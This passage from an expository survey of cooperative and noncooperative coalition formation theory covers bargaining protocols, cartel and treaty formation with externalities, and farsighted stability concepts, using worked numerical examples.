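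In each round of Faruk Gul's 1989 game, two players meet at random, and one offers to buy the other out. A player who sells leaves with the money, and the buyer then controls the resources of both. In every round, each remaining player earns the worth of the coalition she controls. When players are patient, their expected payoffs are close to the Shapley value.

Gul stated this result for efficient equilibria, assuming that efficiency requires every meeting to end in a sale. Hart and Levy (1997), in *Efficiency Does Not Imply Immediate Agreement*, found a counterexample with eight players. Two own identical factories, and the other six each own one unit of raw material. If the factory owners meet first, a sale would leave one player with both factories, so the owners of raw material would have only one trading partner to find instead of two. The players earn more in total if that meeting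 ends without a sale. Hart and Levy therefore restated Gul's theorem for equilibria in which every meeting ends in agreement, which narrows his claim but leaves his mathematics intact. McQuillin and Sugden (2016), in *Backward induction foundations of the Shapley value*, gave a version of the game that players can solve by reasoning backwards from the end, under a different condition on how mergers affect others.

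Hart and Mas-Colell's *Bargaining and Value* (1996) uses a risk of expulsion in place of discounting. A randomly chosen player must make an offer to everybody still present. If anybody refuses, the proposer has a small chance of having to leave with nothing, and otherwise the game starts again. Suppose that chance is 10% in the majority game. Anyone who refuses can expect 1/3 if the proposer stays and 1/2 if she leaves, since the other two can still win without her. The proposer must therefore offer each of them 0.9 × 1/3 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.35, and she keeps 0.3. Averaged over the three possible proposers, every player gets 1/3, her Shapley value. As the risk of expulsion falls to zero, each offer also approaches that division.

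Ray and Vohra object that such rules resemble real bargaining only between two parties, where talks really can break down. Hart and Mas-Colell's players may not make an offer to a smaller group, so the game cannot show who would exclude whom. In the three-player majority game, their protocol leads all three players to share the money, while under the Chatterjee and Okada protocols two of them would take it all.

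Montero Garcia's *A Bargaining Game with Coalition Formation* (1998) avoids part of this objection by returning to Hart and Kurz's idea of a coalition as a bargaining bloc. A seller and two buyers, who value a good differently, can form alliances before they bargain over it. Random offers determine both the alliances and their terms. Each of the three pairs forms with probability one third, regardless of its members' strength, and the expected payoffs equal the Shapley value of a related game.

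### How much depends on procedure

If a change in who speaks next can put a worker out of a job, the predictions may reflect the modeller's choices more than the players' interests. Ray and Vohra call this weakness of bargaining models "uncomfortably familiar". Their main reply is that some conclusions hold for many protocols. When players are interchangeable and patient, and whoever refuses an offer speaks next with a probability above one half, there is an equilibrium in which groups form one after another, each of the size that gives the highest worth per head among the players still present. With five voters and a majority of three, the winning coalition in this equilibrium has exactly three members, as in Hart and Kurz's theory.

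In *Noncooperative Coalitional Bargaining with Generalized Selection of Proposers*, Kawamori (2006) makes each player's chance of proposing depend on who last refused an offer. The rules of Chatterjee and colleagues and of Okada are the two extreme cases. Kawamori looks for conditions under which the grand coalition forms without delay.

This answer explains which group forms better than it explains how the members divide the gains. Even in the majority game, where the players are interchangeable, a share of two thirds is very different from a share of one half, and experimenters have since tested which one people choose. The answer also does not cover players with different roles, such as the employer and her two workers.

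A second defence is that a protocol describes facts about the situation. Ray and Vohra see m as a measure of how easily a refuser can seize the initiative. Okada suggests that the lottery may be an actual rule, stand for an observed frequency (such as how often the largest party in a parliament gets to form the government), or represent chance encounters between workers and employers. When such facts are available, researchers can check whether outcomes depend on procedure as predicted. Such facts are rarely available for private negotiations between firms.

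Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, do not specify a bargaining protocol. They extend Nash's solution to games in which groups of players can also threaten to leave. The players choose the division that maximises the product of their gains over what each could get alone. What a group could obtain by leaving limits which divisions they can choose, but is not part of the product.

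## Offers when outsiders matter: Bloch and Ray–Vohra, 1996–1999

In the bargaining models of the last section, a proposer knows what a coalition will earn as soon as its members agree. With externalities, the coalition's worth also depends on the groups that other players form afterwards, so she has to forecast them.

In Ray and Vohra's three-firm market, whether a firm leaves the monopoly depends on how it expects the other two to respond. If it expected them to respond in the way that hurt it most, it would stay for any share, even zero, which Ray and Vohra call absurd. If it expected them to stay together, it would leave to earn 16 rather than accept an equal share of 12. But the other two would separate, as explained earlier, and all three firms would earn 9. A firm that foresees this stays for any share of at least 9.

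Bloch in 1996 and Ray and Vohra in 1999 built this reasoning into bargaining games. Proposers choose their offers by working out how the remaining players will group themselves. In both games, a coalition cannot change once it has formed.

### Fixed shares, one proposal at a time

Bloch keeps Hart and Kurz's assumption that a valuation fixes every player's payoff in every coalition structure, so players negotiate only about who joins whom.

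1. The first player in a fixed order names a coalition that includes herself.
2. The players she has named answer in turn.
3. If one of them refuses, that player names a coalition next.
4. If all of them accept, the coalition leaves the game for good, and the first remaining player in the order makes the next proposal.

The game ends when everyone belongs to a coalition, and the valuation then determines the payoffs. Delay does not reduce payoffs, but players who never agree get nothing. Since anyone who stands alone gets something, nobody gains by refusing for ever.

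Even so, a stationary equilibrium may not exist. In Bloch's example, player 1 most wants to pair with player 2, player 2 with player 3, and player 3 with player 1. Each prefers either of her two possible pairs to any other arrangement. Suppose player 2 would accept an offer from player 1. Then player 1 would refuse player 3, so player 3 would accept player 2, and player 2 should refuse player 1 in order to pair with player 3. If player 2 would instead refuse player 1, the same reasoning shows that she should accept. Equilibria exist if players can base their answers on how often someone has made the same offer. Bloch notes that the problem would also disappear if players could bargain over their shares.

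A coalition structure is core-stable if no group would gain by leaving, even if the outsiders reacted in the way that suited the group best. Bloch proved that every core-stable structure is an equilibrium outcome of the game, provided that the game has a stationary equilibrium. In the equilibrium that produces such a structure, each player proposes her own group from it and accepts a different group only if she would gain. Any different group contains somebody who would not gain, and she refuses. A stationary equilibrium always exists if there is a core-stable structure for the whole game and for every set of players who might remain after others have left.

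Hart and Kurz's α-stability has no such link. Bloch constructs a five-player game with three α-stable structures and a single equilibrium structure, which is not among the three. Some deviations are easier in the sequential game because coalitions that have already left cannot retaliate, while others are harder because players cannot deviate as a group and must consider everything that will follow.

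### Choosing sizes

When players are interchangeable, only the sizes of the groups matter, and Bloch replaces the game with a simpler one. The first player picks a size and forms a group of that size, then the next remaining player does the same, and so on until nobody remains. Working backwards from the last choice always gives a solution, which is unique if no player gets the same payoff in two different structures.

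The shortcut gives the same group sizes as the symmetric equilibrium of the full game if members of each group receive a higher payoff than members of groups that form later. Otherwise, a player might refuse an early offer in the hope of joining a later group.

Abe's four-player game, which has no γ-stable or δ-stable structure, has a solution here. If the first player forms a pair, the other two do best by staying apart, so they get 6 each and the paired players get 3 each. If she stands alone, everyone after her does the same, and each player gets 4. Members of a group of three would get 2 each, and members of a group of four would get 1 each. All four players therefore stand alone. Two pairs would give everyone 5, but the first pair cannot make the other two players pair up.

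Bloch also applied the method to Hart and Kurz's majority votes. When a bare majority is enough, a coalition with just enough votes to win usually forms. With higher thresholds, players can do as well in smaller blocs. If four of five votes are needed, players 1 and 2 can form a pair and expect players 3 and 4 to form another. The two pairs can win together without player 5, but neither can win without the other, so each of the four players gets 1/4, as she would in a bloc of four. In the ten-voter game that has no α-stable structure, the coalition of eight need not form in equilibrium.

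### Bargaining over shares as well

Ray and Vohra removed the fixed division. A proposer names a coalition and proposes how to split its worth. Since that worth depends on what the others do later, she has to propose a split for every coalition structure that could still arise. For example, if player 1 invites player 2 in a four-player game, she proposes one split for when players 3 and 4 pair up and another for when they stay apart. The rest of the game follows the refuser-proposes rule of the last section, with the same discount factor d.

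Ray and Vohra proved that this game always has a stationary equilibrium. Proposers may have to choose at random which coalition to approach, but no other choice needs to be random. Their three-player example shows why randomness can be unavoidable. Players 1 and 3 earn 1 as a pair, and player 2 then gets 0.1. Players 2 and 3 earn 0.3 as a pair, and player 1 then gets nothing. If all three stand alone, player 1 gets 0.9 and the others get nothing. In every other arrangement, all players get nothing.

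Once player 2 has left to stand alone, player 1 can count on almost 0.9, because she too could stand alone. Suppose the players are very patient. If everyone is sure that player 2 will leave, player 1 waits for her to do so, and player 3 can expect only about 0.1. Player 2 would then do better to pair with player 3, give her about 0.1 and keep about 0.2. If everyone is instead sure that player 2 will pair with player 3 when she can, player 1 gains nothing by waiting, so players 1 and 3 would split their 1 about equally. Player 3 then asks player 2 for about half a unit, which is more than the two of them could earn together, so player 2 does better to leave. In equilibrium, player 2 leaves with a probability that approaches 8/9 as d approaches 1.

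### The highest predicted worth per head

For identical players, Ray and Vohra give a procedure that predicts the coalition structure. It works backwards. If only one player remains, she stands alone. With more players remaining, take each size that the next group could have and do three things:

- Use the results for smaller numbers of remaining players to fill in the groups that would follow.
- Find the worth of the next group in the resulting structure.
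- Divide that worth by the number of members.

The next group to form has the size that gives the highest worth per member, or the larger size if there is a tie. Repeating this step back to the start, when all the players are present, gives the full structure.

When players are patient, this structure forms in every equilibrium that has some chance of an acceptable offer at each stage. If the next group has t members and is worth V, the proposer gets V/(1 + d(t − 1)) and each partner gets d times that amount. The shares become equal as d approaches 1, so identical players who are patient would agree on nearly the equal division that Bloch assumed.

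The rule for ties follows from the same formula. If two group sizes have the same worth per head, a, the proposer gets ta/(1 + d(t − 1)), which is larger for the larger group whenever d is below 1. With d = 0.9, she gets a payoff of a on her own and about 1.08a in a group of four.

In the public-goods example, each member of a group of three gets 12, and each member of a pair gets 7. If player 1 stands alone, players 2 and 3 do best as a pair, and she gets 16. She therefore stands alone and the other two cooperate.

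This outcome depends on patience. In a group of three, the proposer keeps 36/(1 + 2d), which is more than 16 when d is below 0.625. Impatient players therefore reach full cooperation, because a partner who loses a lot by waiting accepts a small share.

The outcome also depends on the rule that player 1 cannot return, since all three could gain by bringing her back. Montero, discussed below, suggests that such a rule may fit cases where forming a coalition involves costs that players cannot recover. Models in which players can reopen agreements give different results.

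### Why cartels leave some firms out

Both games give clear predictions for the Cournot market described earlier, where each of q competing groups earns 1/(q + 1)² in total, whatever its size. Suppose there are five firms.

If firm 1 stands alone, the other four can form a cartel, which earns 1/9, or 1/36 for each member. If they all separate, five groups compete and each firm also earns 1/36. No other choice gives a member of the next group more than 1/48. Under the rule for ties, the four stay together, so firm 1 earns 1/9. The table compares the first firm's options.

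| Size of the first group | What the other firms do | Each member of the first group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | form a cartel of four | 1/9 |
| 2 | stand alone | 1/50 |
| 3 | stand alone | 1/48 |
| 4 | the last firm is alone | 1/36 |
| 5 | – | 1/20 |

The first firm therefore stays out and the other four form a cartel. Bloch's players do not discount the future, so nothing breaks the tie, and his model has two possible outcomes for five firms. If the other four would separate after the first firm left, that firm would earn only 1/36 by leaving, so all five would stay together.

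The general rule follows from the same comparison. Suppose L firms have already decided to stand alone and m remain. As a cartel, each of the m firms earns 1/[m(L + 2)²]. If they all separate, each earns 1/(m + L + 1)². The cartel pays at least as much if

(m + L + 1)² − m(L + 2)² = (m − 1)(m − (L + 1)²) ≥ 0,

which for two or more firms means m ≥ (L + 1)². A cartel therefore pays only if enough firms remain, and each further outsider raises the number needed. Firms keep leaving as long as the others would still form a cartel without them. They stop at the point where one more departure would make the cartel collapse.

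In a market of n firms, the number of outsiders is the smallest L for which n − L < (L + 2)² + 1. With four firms or fewer, L is zero and every firm joins the cartel. Markets of 5 to 10 firms have one outsider, and markets of 11 to 18 have two. With 100 firms, there are eight outsiders and a cartel of 92, and each outsider earns 92 times as much as a cartel member. Ray and Vohra proved that no other structure can arise in equilibrium, except by changing which firms are the outsiders.

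This compares well with Hart and Kurz's notions, under which a market of three or more firms has no δ-stable structure and a full monopoly is always γ-stable. In the sequential game, how the deserted firms react depends on their profits, so they separate in a market of three and stay together in a market of five. The outcome is inefficient only for the firms, which in a market of five earn 2/9 in total instead of 1/4. Customers gain because two competing groups produce a third more than a monopoly.

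### Larger treaties

Ray and Vohra (2001), in *Coalitional Power and Public Goods*, applied the method to regions that can cut pollution. One of their examples has the same payoffs as the simple treaty model discussed earlier, in which no treaty with more than three signatories is stable.

With three regions, a region gets 4.5 whether it stands alone while the other two pair up or cooperates with both, so the rule for ties leads to full cooperation. With four regions, one can stand alone and rely on the other three to cooperate. It stays out because this gives it 9.5, against 8 under full cooperation.

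With five regions, full cooperation returns. If one region stood alone, the other four would split into a group of three and a single region, and the first region would get 10.5. Two regions that formed a pair would get 11 each, while all five together get 12.5 each. Full cooperation next occurs with 8 regions, and then with 13. A large group can hold together if the regions left after a departure would break up.

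For numbers in between, several groups form, and the largest forms last. With 100 regions, the same backward calculation gives groups of 1, 5, 20 and 74. The average payoff is about 3,835, compared with 5,000 under full cooperation and just over 105 when three regions sign a treaty and the other 97 stay out.

The last 74 regions stay together because a departure would set off further ones. If one region left, it would get 3,155.5 instead of 3,164, because the other 73 would split into groups of 5, 20 and 48. The internal stability test assumes that the 73 would stay together, which would give the region that left 5,755.5.

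Ray and Vohra also put limits on how badly cooperation can fail in their model. If k groups form among n regions, then 2ᵏ⁻¹ is less than n, so 100 regions can form at most seven groups. The total gain is always more than what half as many regions could achieve by cooperating fully, which guarantees more than one eighth of the maximum with the costs used here.

### Inefficiency without a need to share

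As the last section explained, a ringleader who keeps a coalition's whole worth chooses the most productive group when there are no externalities. Ray and Vohra show in their survey that she might not do so when there are externalities.

Their example has six identical players, and only three kinds of coalition structure earn anything:

| Group sizes | Worth of each group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 3 | 4 and 4 | 8 |
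| 3, 2, 1 | 2, 5 and 0.5 | 7.5 |
| 2, 2, 1, 1 | 3, 3, 0.5 and 0.5 | 7 |

Each ringleader picks a group from the remaining players and keeps everything the group earns. If the first ringleader forms a group of three, the next earns 4 by forming another group of three and 5 by forming a pair, so she forms a pair and the first earns only 2. If the first forms a pair, the next does best with a pair too, and each earns 3. The first therefore forms a pair, which leads to the lowest total of the three outcomes. This happens even though she does not have to share her group's earnings, because she cannot commit the next ringleader to a group of three.

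### Refusing on purpose

The prediction that groups will form to maximize worth per head assumes that proposers want other players to accept. They may not if the last players to form a group do better than the first. Ray and Vohra give an example with five identical players.

| Coalition structure | Worth of each group |
|---|---|
| 1234\|5 | 6 and 2 |
| 123\|45 | 3 and 8 |
| 123\|4\|5 | 10, and almost nothing for the others |
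| 12\|3\|4\|5 | 0.1, and 3 for each of the others |
| any other | almost nothing |

With five players, a group of three would earn 10 if the other two stayed separate. But those two would form a pair to earn 8, which leaves the three with 3 between them. The procedure therefore predicts a group of four, whose members get 1.5 each. The player left out gets 2, so every player would prefer to be the one left out.

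When players are patient, this game has no equilibrium in which players accept every offer. In one equilibrium, a single player makes only offers she knows the others will refuse, waits until the other four have formed a group, and then receives a payoff of 2. The predicted coalition structure still forms.

In another equilibrium, players 4 and 5 both hold out. Players 1, 2 and 3 form a group and get about 1 each, and players 4 and 5 then pair up and get about 4 each. Player 1 cannot gain by inviting player 4 into a group of four, because player 4 would demand about 4 of the 6 units and players 2 and 3 would take about 1 each, leaving nothing for player 1. The result, 123|45, differs from the prediction and has a total of 11 instead of 8.

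Ray and Vohra found conditions that limit the problem. If worth per head never rises from one group to the next, patient players have an equilibrium in which nobody refuses an offer, and it produces the predicted structure. Other equilibria may still exist. The example would meet this condition if the player outside the group of four got 1 instead of 2, but players 4 and 5 could still hold out as before. A stronger condition, which the Cournot market satisfies, rules out such equilibria. It requires that worth per head also never rise when the size of the next group is limited. They left open whether every game has at least one equilibrium with the predicted structure.

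### A different rule for choosing proposers

When players differ, Ray and Vohra still compute the structures that can arise without refusals. At each stage, they apply the last section's procedure for unequal players to the worths that players predict. But the result may depend on who makes the first offer, as in the example with worths of 3 and 4.

The prediction is more robust when players are identical. Ray and Vohra report in their survey that the earlier result, for players who speak next with probability above one half after refusing, also holds in games with externalities if worth per head never rises from one group to the next. If worth per head strictly falls and a player who refuses can leave at once to stand alone, any positive probability of speaking next is enough.

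Montero (2021), in *Coalition Formation in Games with Externalities*, studied the case in which a lottery picks every proposer. She proved that deliberate refusals disappear if merging groups never reduces their joint worth while the other groups stay the same. Even then, the players may not all cooperate. If they all join together immediately, however patient they are, their expected payoffs must lie in the core of the game that gives each coalition what it would earn after the outsiders' equilibrium response.

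In the public-goods example, a player who stands alone earns 16 after the other two respond, so a division in this core would have to total at least 48, but only 36 is available. Under a fair lottery, full cooperation is therefore certain only if players are somewhat impatient. Let w be the payoff each player expects before the draw. A proposer who invites both others pays them dw each and keeps 36 − 2dw, while one who stands alone gets 16. If d is at most 5/6, inviting everyone is at least as good as standing alone. Above 5/6, proposers sometimes invite everyone and sometimes stand alone, which requires the two payoffs to be equal, so dw = 10. The three players then expect 30/d in total. Since the total is 36 with full cooperation and 30 without it, full cooperation occurs with probability 5(1 − d)/d, which is 56% when d is 0.9 and 5% when d is 0.99.

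Under the refuser-proposes rule, which puts responders in a stronger position, full cooperation already fails once d is above 0.625.

Montero uses two games without externalities to show that the lottery does not always lead to a higher total. In both, five identical players earn 14 in a group of three and 18 in a group of four. Under the refuser-proposes rule, patient players form a group of three, which has the higher worth per head. Under the lottery, they form a group of four. In the first game, no other group earns anything, so the lottery gives the higher total, 18 against 14. In the second, a pair earns 5 and a single player nothing, so the two players left out of the group of three form a pair, and the refuser-proposes rule gives the higher total, 19 against 18.

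The lottery can also give identical players unequal payoffs. In another of Montero's examples, a group of three earns 9 and the remaining pair then earns 8. In one equilibrium, every proposer includes players 1 and 2 in a group of three. Because these two nearly always end up in the group that earns less per member, they expect only about 2.5 each and accept low offers, which is why everyone invites them. The other three expect about 4 each.

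A more radical change of protocol can restore efficiency even when agreements are irreversible. Ray and Vohra describe a model by Xue and Zhang in which all players bid on every possible move, and the move with the highest total bid takes place. A player can therefore influence a move that affects her payoff but does not change her own group. In the public-goods example, players 2 and 3 could bid against player 1's departure. Xue and Zhang showed that at least one stationary equilibrium of their game is efficient.

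## Thinking several moves ahead: farsighted stability, 1994–2020s

Bargaining games show how outsiders react to a new coalition, but their predictions depend on who speaks and when. Hart and Kurz avoided such games for that reason. *Equilibrium Binding Agreements* (Ray and Vohra, 1997) quotes their complaint that dynamic theories need "additional (arbitrary) assumptions", such as the order in which players talk. But the groups in Hart and Kurz's own model are short-sighted and consider only the immediate result of a move. From the 1990s onwards, several theorists still let groups move without a protocol, but also let them foresee where a series of moves will end.

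### Chains of moves

Ray and Vohra use an example by Licun Xue to show why foresight matters. Two players start with a payoff of 1 each. Player 1 can move them both to a position where each gets 0, and from there player 2 can move them to one where each gets 10. Player 1 will make the first move only if she foresees the second.

A farsighted objection is a chain of moves in which every group that moves prefers the final position to the one it leaves, regardless of payoffs along the way. In coalition formation, a position is a coalition structure, and a group moves by leaving its partners and arranging its own members as it likes. The partners left behind stay together at first, as in model δ, but they can move later in the chain.

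Chander's defence of the γ forecast relied on such a chain. Starting from 23|1 in the public-goods example, player 2 leaves player 3, and then all three form the grand coalition. Player 1 ends up worse off than she was in 23|1, but player 2 can leave without her consent. After that, her payoff is 12 if she joins the grand coalition and 6 if the players stay separate.

Player 1 can go the other way in a single move, by leaving the grand coalition and getting 16. Chains alone therefore do not show where the players will end up. Player 2 should leave player 3 only if the grand coalition would last, and it would last only if player 1 expected her departure to fail. That depends on whether player 2 would leave player 3. Theorists have dealt with this circularity in several ways.

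### Moves that might end badly

Chwe's *Farsighted Coalitional Stability* (1994) studies groups that form freely and act in public but cannot sign binding contracts. His solution, the largest consistent set, assumes that a group holds back from a move that might end badly. A position belongs to the set if every possible move away from it could lead, at once or after a chain of further farsighted moves, to a position in the set where some member of the group that first moved is no better off than before.

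One can find the set by starting with all the positions, removing any that some group could leave without this risk, and repeating with the rest. In the public-goods example, this removes only 1|2|3. Players 2 and 3 each get 6 there, and if they form a pair, every possible ending gives each of them at least 7. The grand coalition stays because the two-move chain might bring back a player who left, and she would gain nothing. The structure 23|1 stays because player 2 might end up in the same pair again if she left player 3.

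These are the same four structures that are γ-stable. The set tends to be large because one bad ending is enough to deter a move, however unlikely that ending is. Dutta and Vohra (2017), in *Rational expectations and farsighted stability*, consider the set good at identifying positions that cannot be stable. Its advantage is that it often exists when other solutions do not. Béal, Durieu and Solal (2007), in *Farsighted Coalitional Stability in TU-games*, proved that it is never empty in games where a characteristic function gives each coalition a worth that its members can divide freely.

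### When groups can only break up

Ray and Vohra's 1997 theory avoids the circularity by restricting the moves. All players start in one coalition. A group may leave permanently to form its own coalition, which may later split again, but nobody can join another coalition. Since coalitions can only get smaller, one can find which are stable by working backwards from the structure in which every player is alone, which is stable because it cannot split further.

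Any other structure is unstable if a group can leave and bring about a more divided structure that is itself stable and that its members prefer. Sometimes this requires other groups to leave too. The first group can count on them only if, whenever some of them stayed with their old partners, the resulting structure would be unstable and one of the groups that stayed would gain by completing the change. The agreements that survive are called equilibrium binding agreements. Because negotiations start with everyone together, Ray and Vohra predict the least divided structure that is stable.

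In the public-goods example, a pair is stable, so a player who leaves the grand coalition can rely on getting 16. The grand coalition therefore fails, and one player stands alone while the other two cooperate. Transfers do not help, because any division of 36 gives somebody 12 or less, and that player would gain by leaving. In Ray and Vohra's three-firm market, the monopoly survives because the remaining two firms would separate if one left. With five to eight firms the monopoly fails, and with nine it can hold again.

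Another of their examples shows why cooperation appears and disappears as the number of players grows. Each of n people has one unit of money. Providing y units of a public good costs y and gives everyone a benefit of √y. A group of s people does best by providing s²/4 units, and only the largest group contributes. If that group has s members, each of them ends up with 1 + s/4 and everyone else with 1 + s/2.

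If three people all cooperate, they get 1.75 each, but one who leaves gets 2 because the other two keep cooperating. If four people all cooperate, they get 2 each. When one of them leaves, the remaining three are unstable, so another leaves and only a pair keeps cooperating. The first to leave then gets 2, the same as if she had stayed, so she has no reason to leave. In general, leaving pays if more than half of the original group would keep cooperating, so full cooperation lasts only when the number of people is a power of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on). Among 100 people, the largest group that can last has 64 members, who get 17 each, while the other 36 get 33 each. Under full cooperation, everyone would get 26.

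Ray and Vohra also proved that, for any three or more players with at least three strategies each, there are games in which every binding agreement is inefficient, and this remains true after any small change in the payoffs.

In this theory, a group is optimistic about leaving, because it needs to prefer only one of the stable outcomes that could follow. This optimism makes no difference in the public-goods example, where the two players left behind have no reason to separate, but it matters more when several outcomes are possible. Diamantoudi (2003), in *Equilibrium binding agreements under diverse behavioral assumptions*, developed three versions of the theory in which a group considers all the likely outcomes of leaving.

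The ban on returning is harder to defend. Ray and Vohra ask why players would not renegotiate an inefficient outcome, and call this a serious issue that their model neglects.

### When any group can move

Diamantoudi and Xue (2007), in *Coalitions, agreements and efficiency*, removed the ban. They first showed that equilibrium binding agreements are a version of the stable set, a concept that von Neumann and Morgenstern introduced in 1944, and then extended it to moves by any group. The result is the farsighted stable set, which is a set of positions with two properties:

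- **Internal stability:** no position in the set has a farsighted objection that ends at another position in the set.
- **External stability:** every position outside the set has a farsighted objection that ends at a position in it.

In the public-goods example, the grand coalition now forms a farsighted stable set by itself. The two-move chain leads to it from any structure with a pair, and three single players can move to it directly. If player 1 deserts, the same chain brings her payoff back to 12, so she gains nothing.

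However, 23|1 is also a farsighted stable set by itself. Player 1 can reach it from the grand coalition by leaving, and players 2 and 3 can reach it from 1|2|3 by forming a pair. From 13|2, player 1 leaves player 3, and players 2 and 3 then form a pair. By symmetry, 13|2 and 12|3 are farsighted stable sets too. Removing the ban therefore makes full cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

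Both predictions depend on what the players expect to happen when all three stand alone. Player 2 gives up 7 for 6 because she expects everyone to sign next, although player 1 might hold out until players 2 and 3 formed a pair again. Ray and Vohra describe a chain to 23|1 in which all three players join together and player 1 then leaves. Player 1 has to expect to leave first, although players 2 and 3 have the same reason to go. The definition allows such optimism because it requires only that a suitable chain exist.

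Diamantoudi and Xue's general result, as Ray and Vohra report it, covers games in which full cooperation is efficient and better for everyone than standing alone. It also requires that in every other structure, some member of a group of two or more prefers full cooperation. These members can then leave one after another until everybody is alone, and then all the players can join together.

Cartels meet this condition. With five Cournot firms, each earns 1/20 in the monopoly. Suppose firm 1 has left and earns 1/9, while the other four earn 1/36 each. Firm 2 leaves them, then firm 3 leaves a trio earning 1/48 per firm, and firm 4 leaves a pair earning 1/50 per firm. All five firms now earn 1/36 and can return to the monopoly. Firm 1 is then back at 1/20, so it gained nothing by leaving. But the chain requires three more firms to leave in turn, each trusting the rest to follow. Diamantoudi and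 Xue also found that inefficient agreements can still arise in other games.

Looking ahead also ends the cycle in Abe's four-player game, which has no γ-stable or δ-stable structure. The three structures that split the players into two pairs, where everyone gets 5, form a farsighted stable set. If player 1 left 12|34, the moves in the cycle would return her payoff to 5, so she would gain nothing by leaving.

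### Who decides what outsiders get?

In all these examples, a valuation fixes the payoffs. If players can divide a total freely, the theory must also specify what a moving group can decide for players outside it. Older versions let the group impose any division it liked on outsiders, an assumption Ray and Vohra call "clearly unreasonable".

In their example, players 1, 2 and 3 earn 6 together, any two of them earn 2, and player 4 contributes nothing to any group. Suppose that players 1, 2 and 3 have 2 each. Player 4 could start the following chain:

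1. Player 4 gives all 6 units to player 1.
2. Player 2, who now has nothing, gives all 6 to player 4.
3. Players 1 and 2, who both have nothing, form a pair with 1 each and leave 4 for player 4.

Everyone who moves gains in the end, so the division that gives players 1 to 4 payoffs of 1, 1, 0 and 4 can form a farsighted stable set by itself, even though player 4 contributes nothing. This absurd result disappears if a group can set only its own members' payoffs. Dutta and Vohra note that sensible limits of this kind lead to very different and more plausible predictions.

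### The players left behind

The recursive core uses the same test as the ordinary core, whether a group could do better by leaving, but with a different forecast about outsiders and without chains. A group that leaves is committed for good, and the players left behind face a smaller version of the same problem. The departing group expects them to settle on an agreement in their own core and, if there are several, assumes the one that is worst for it. The calculation starts with a single remaining player and works up to the whole game.

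In Ray and Vohra's three-firm market, a lone deserter therefore expects 9, and an equal division of the monopoly's profit is in the recursive core. In the public-goods example, a deserter expects 16, so the recursive core is empty.

Unlike α-stability, the recursive core excludes threats that outsiders would not want to carry out. But it gives no answer if some set of remaining players would have an empty core. Suppose player 1 would earn 5 by leaving, however the other three reacted. If those three could never agree among themselves, as in the majority game, the definition would leave player 1's worth undefined, although 5 is the obvious figure. László Kóczy proposed optimistic and pessimistic versions that both give 5 in this case.

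The four approaches give different predictions for the public-goods example.

| Approach | Who can move | What a moving group expects | Structures that last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest consistent set | any group | fears any possible bad ending | 123, 12\|3, 13\|2 and 23\|1 |
| Equilibrium binding agreements | part of an existing group | hopes for any stable ending it prefers | 12\|3, 13\|2 and 23\|1 |
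| Farsighted stable set | any group | hopes for any stable ending it prefers | any one of 123, 12\|3, 13\|2 and 23\|1 |
| Recursive core | any group, once | outsiders settle in their own core | none |

### Expectations that fit together

Neither optimism nor pessimism is right in general. Ray and Vohra show this with two players who start with 1 each. Player 1 can give up her 1 and let player 2 choose between two endings:

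- **First case:** the choices are 10 for each player, or nothing for player 1 and 20 for player 2. Player 2 will choose the second, so player 1 should stay where she is.
- **Second case:** the choices are 10 for player 1 and 20 for player 2, or nothing for player 1 and 10 for player 2. Player 2 will choose the first, so player 1 should move.

The farsighted stable set predicts that player 1 moves in both cases, because one possible good ending is enough to justify the move. The largest consistent set allows her to stay in both, since a single possible bad ending can deter her. Neither concept takes into account which ending player 2 would choose.

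Dutta and Vohra therefore give all players one shared forecast, which assigns to each position the next move, if any, and the group that will make it. The forecast must meet three conditions. Where the players expect no move, no group could gain by making one. Where they expect a move, every group that moves along the path prefers the final position to the one it leaves. And a group that moves has no other move that would lead to an outcome all its members prefer. A stricter version also requires that no other group that includes one of the movers could do better for all its own members by moving instead.

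The shared forecast also rules out beliefs that depend on the past. Suppose player 1 can produce 1 with either or both of players 2 and 3, who can produce nothing without her. In one farsighted stable set, player 1 always gets 0.4, and the other two can divide the remaining 0.6 in any way. If players 1 and 2 have 0.5 each, players 2 and 3 can withdraw together, which leaves everyone with nothing, and expect a new agreement that gives player 2 more than 0.5. If players 1 and 3 have 0.5 each, players 2 and 3 can make the same withdrawal, but now player 3 has to expect more than 0.5. No agreement can give both of them more than 0.5, so the agreement they expect has to depend on what each player had before the withdrawal.

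Dutta and Vohra find a much smaller stable set when players share a forecast. In one example, the set contains only three divisions among players 1, 2 and 3, namely (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), (0.7, 0.3, 0) and (0.7, 0, 0.3). In some games, no set meets their conditions.

Their remedy does not settle the public-goods example, however. They proved that a farsighted stable set passes even the stricter test if every position in it gives the same payoffs, because no group can then choose better payoffs and no two groups can expect different ones. In the example, the grand coalition passes, and so does each structure with one player outside. The outcome therefore depends on which of these structures the players all expect.

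Vartiainen instead let players' expectations depend on how a position arose. He found that the process can then stop only at positions in Chwe's largest consistent set. That set is therefore a useful outer limit on which positions can last, even though its pessimistic assumption describes players' beliefs poorly.

### When looking ahead changes nothing

Farsightedness matters less without externalities. Ray and Vohra show that if groups can only break up, and each group's worth does not depend on the other groups, the core is the same whether players are farsighted or short-sighted.

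In 2016, Abe found a similar coincidence in majority votes, although these do have externalities under the Owen value. When a bare majority wins and all voters are interchangeable, the farsighted stable set contains exactly those structures in which some group has just enough votes to win. These are also the stable structures when groups are short-sighted and pessimistic, meaning that they leave only if they would gain however the outsiders regrouped.

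An example with seven voters shows why the two agree. In 1234|567, four votes win and each of the four winners gets 1/4. If player 1 leaves and nobody else moves, the parties have one, three and three votes. Any two of them can win, so each party gets 1/3. A short-sighted player, expecting no reaction, would therefore leave. But players 2, 3, 4 and 5 now get only 1/9 each, and they can unite to win and get 1/4 each, leaving player 1 with nothing. Even if player 1 joined the next winning group, she would get only 1/4 again, since no stable structure gives anyone more.

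## Agreements that can be changed: coalition formation over time, 1998–2026

The farsighted players of the last section care only about where a chain of moves ends. A player who leaves the grand coalition in the public-goods example and soon returns gains nothing, because her earnings in between don't count. But a deserter may earn 16 for a year or two before the others react, and that can be reason enough to leave. In the models of this section, players earn payoffs in every period while coalitions form, break up and form again. Players can also revise their agreements, as when a customs union admits a new member or a merged firm spins off a division.

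### Renegotiable and temporary agreements

Ray and Vohra distinguish two kinds of agreement that players can change. A renegotiable agreement stays in force until its signatories agree to alter it. A temporary agreement expires after a fixed time, and its signatories can then make other agreements.

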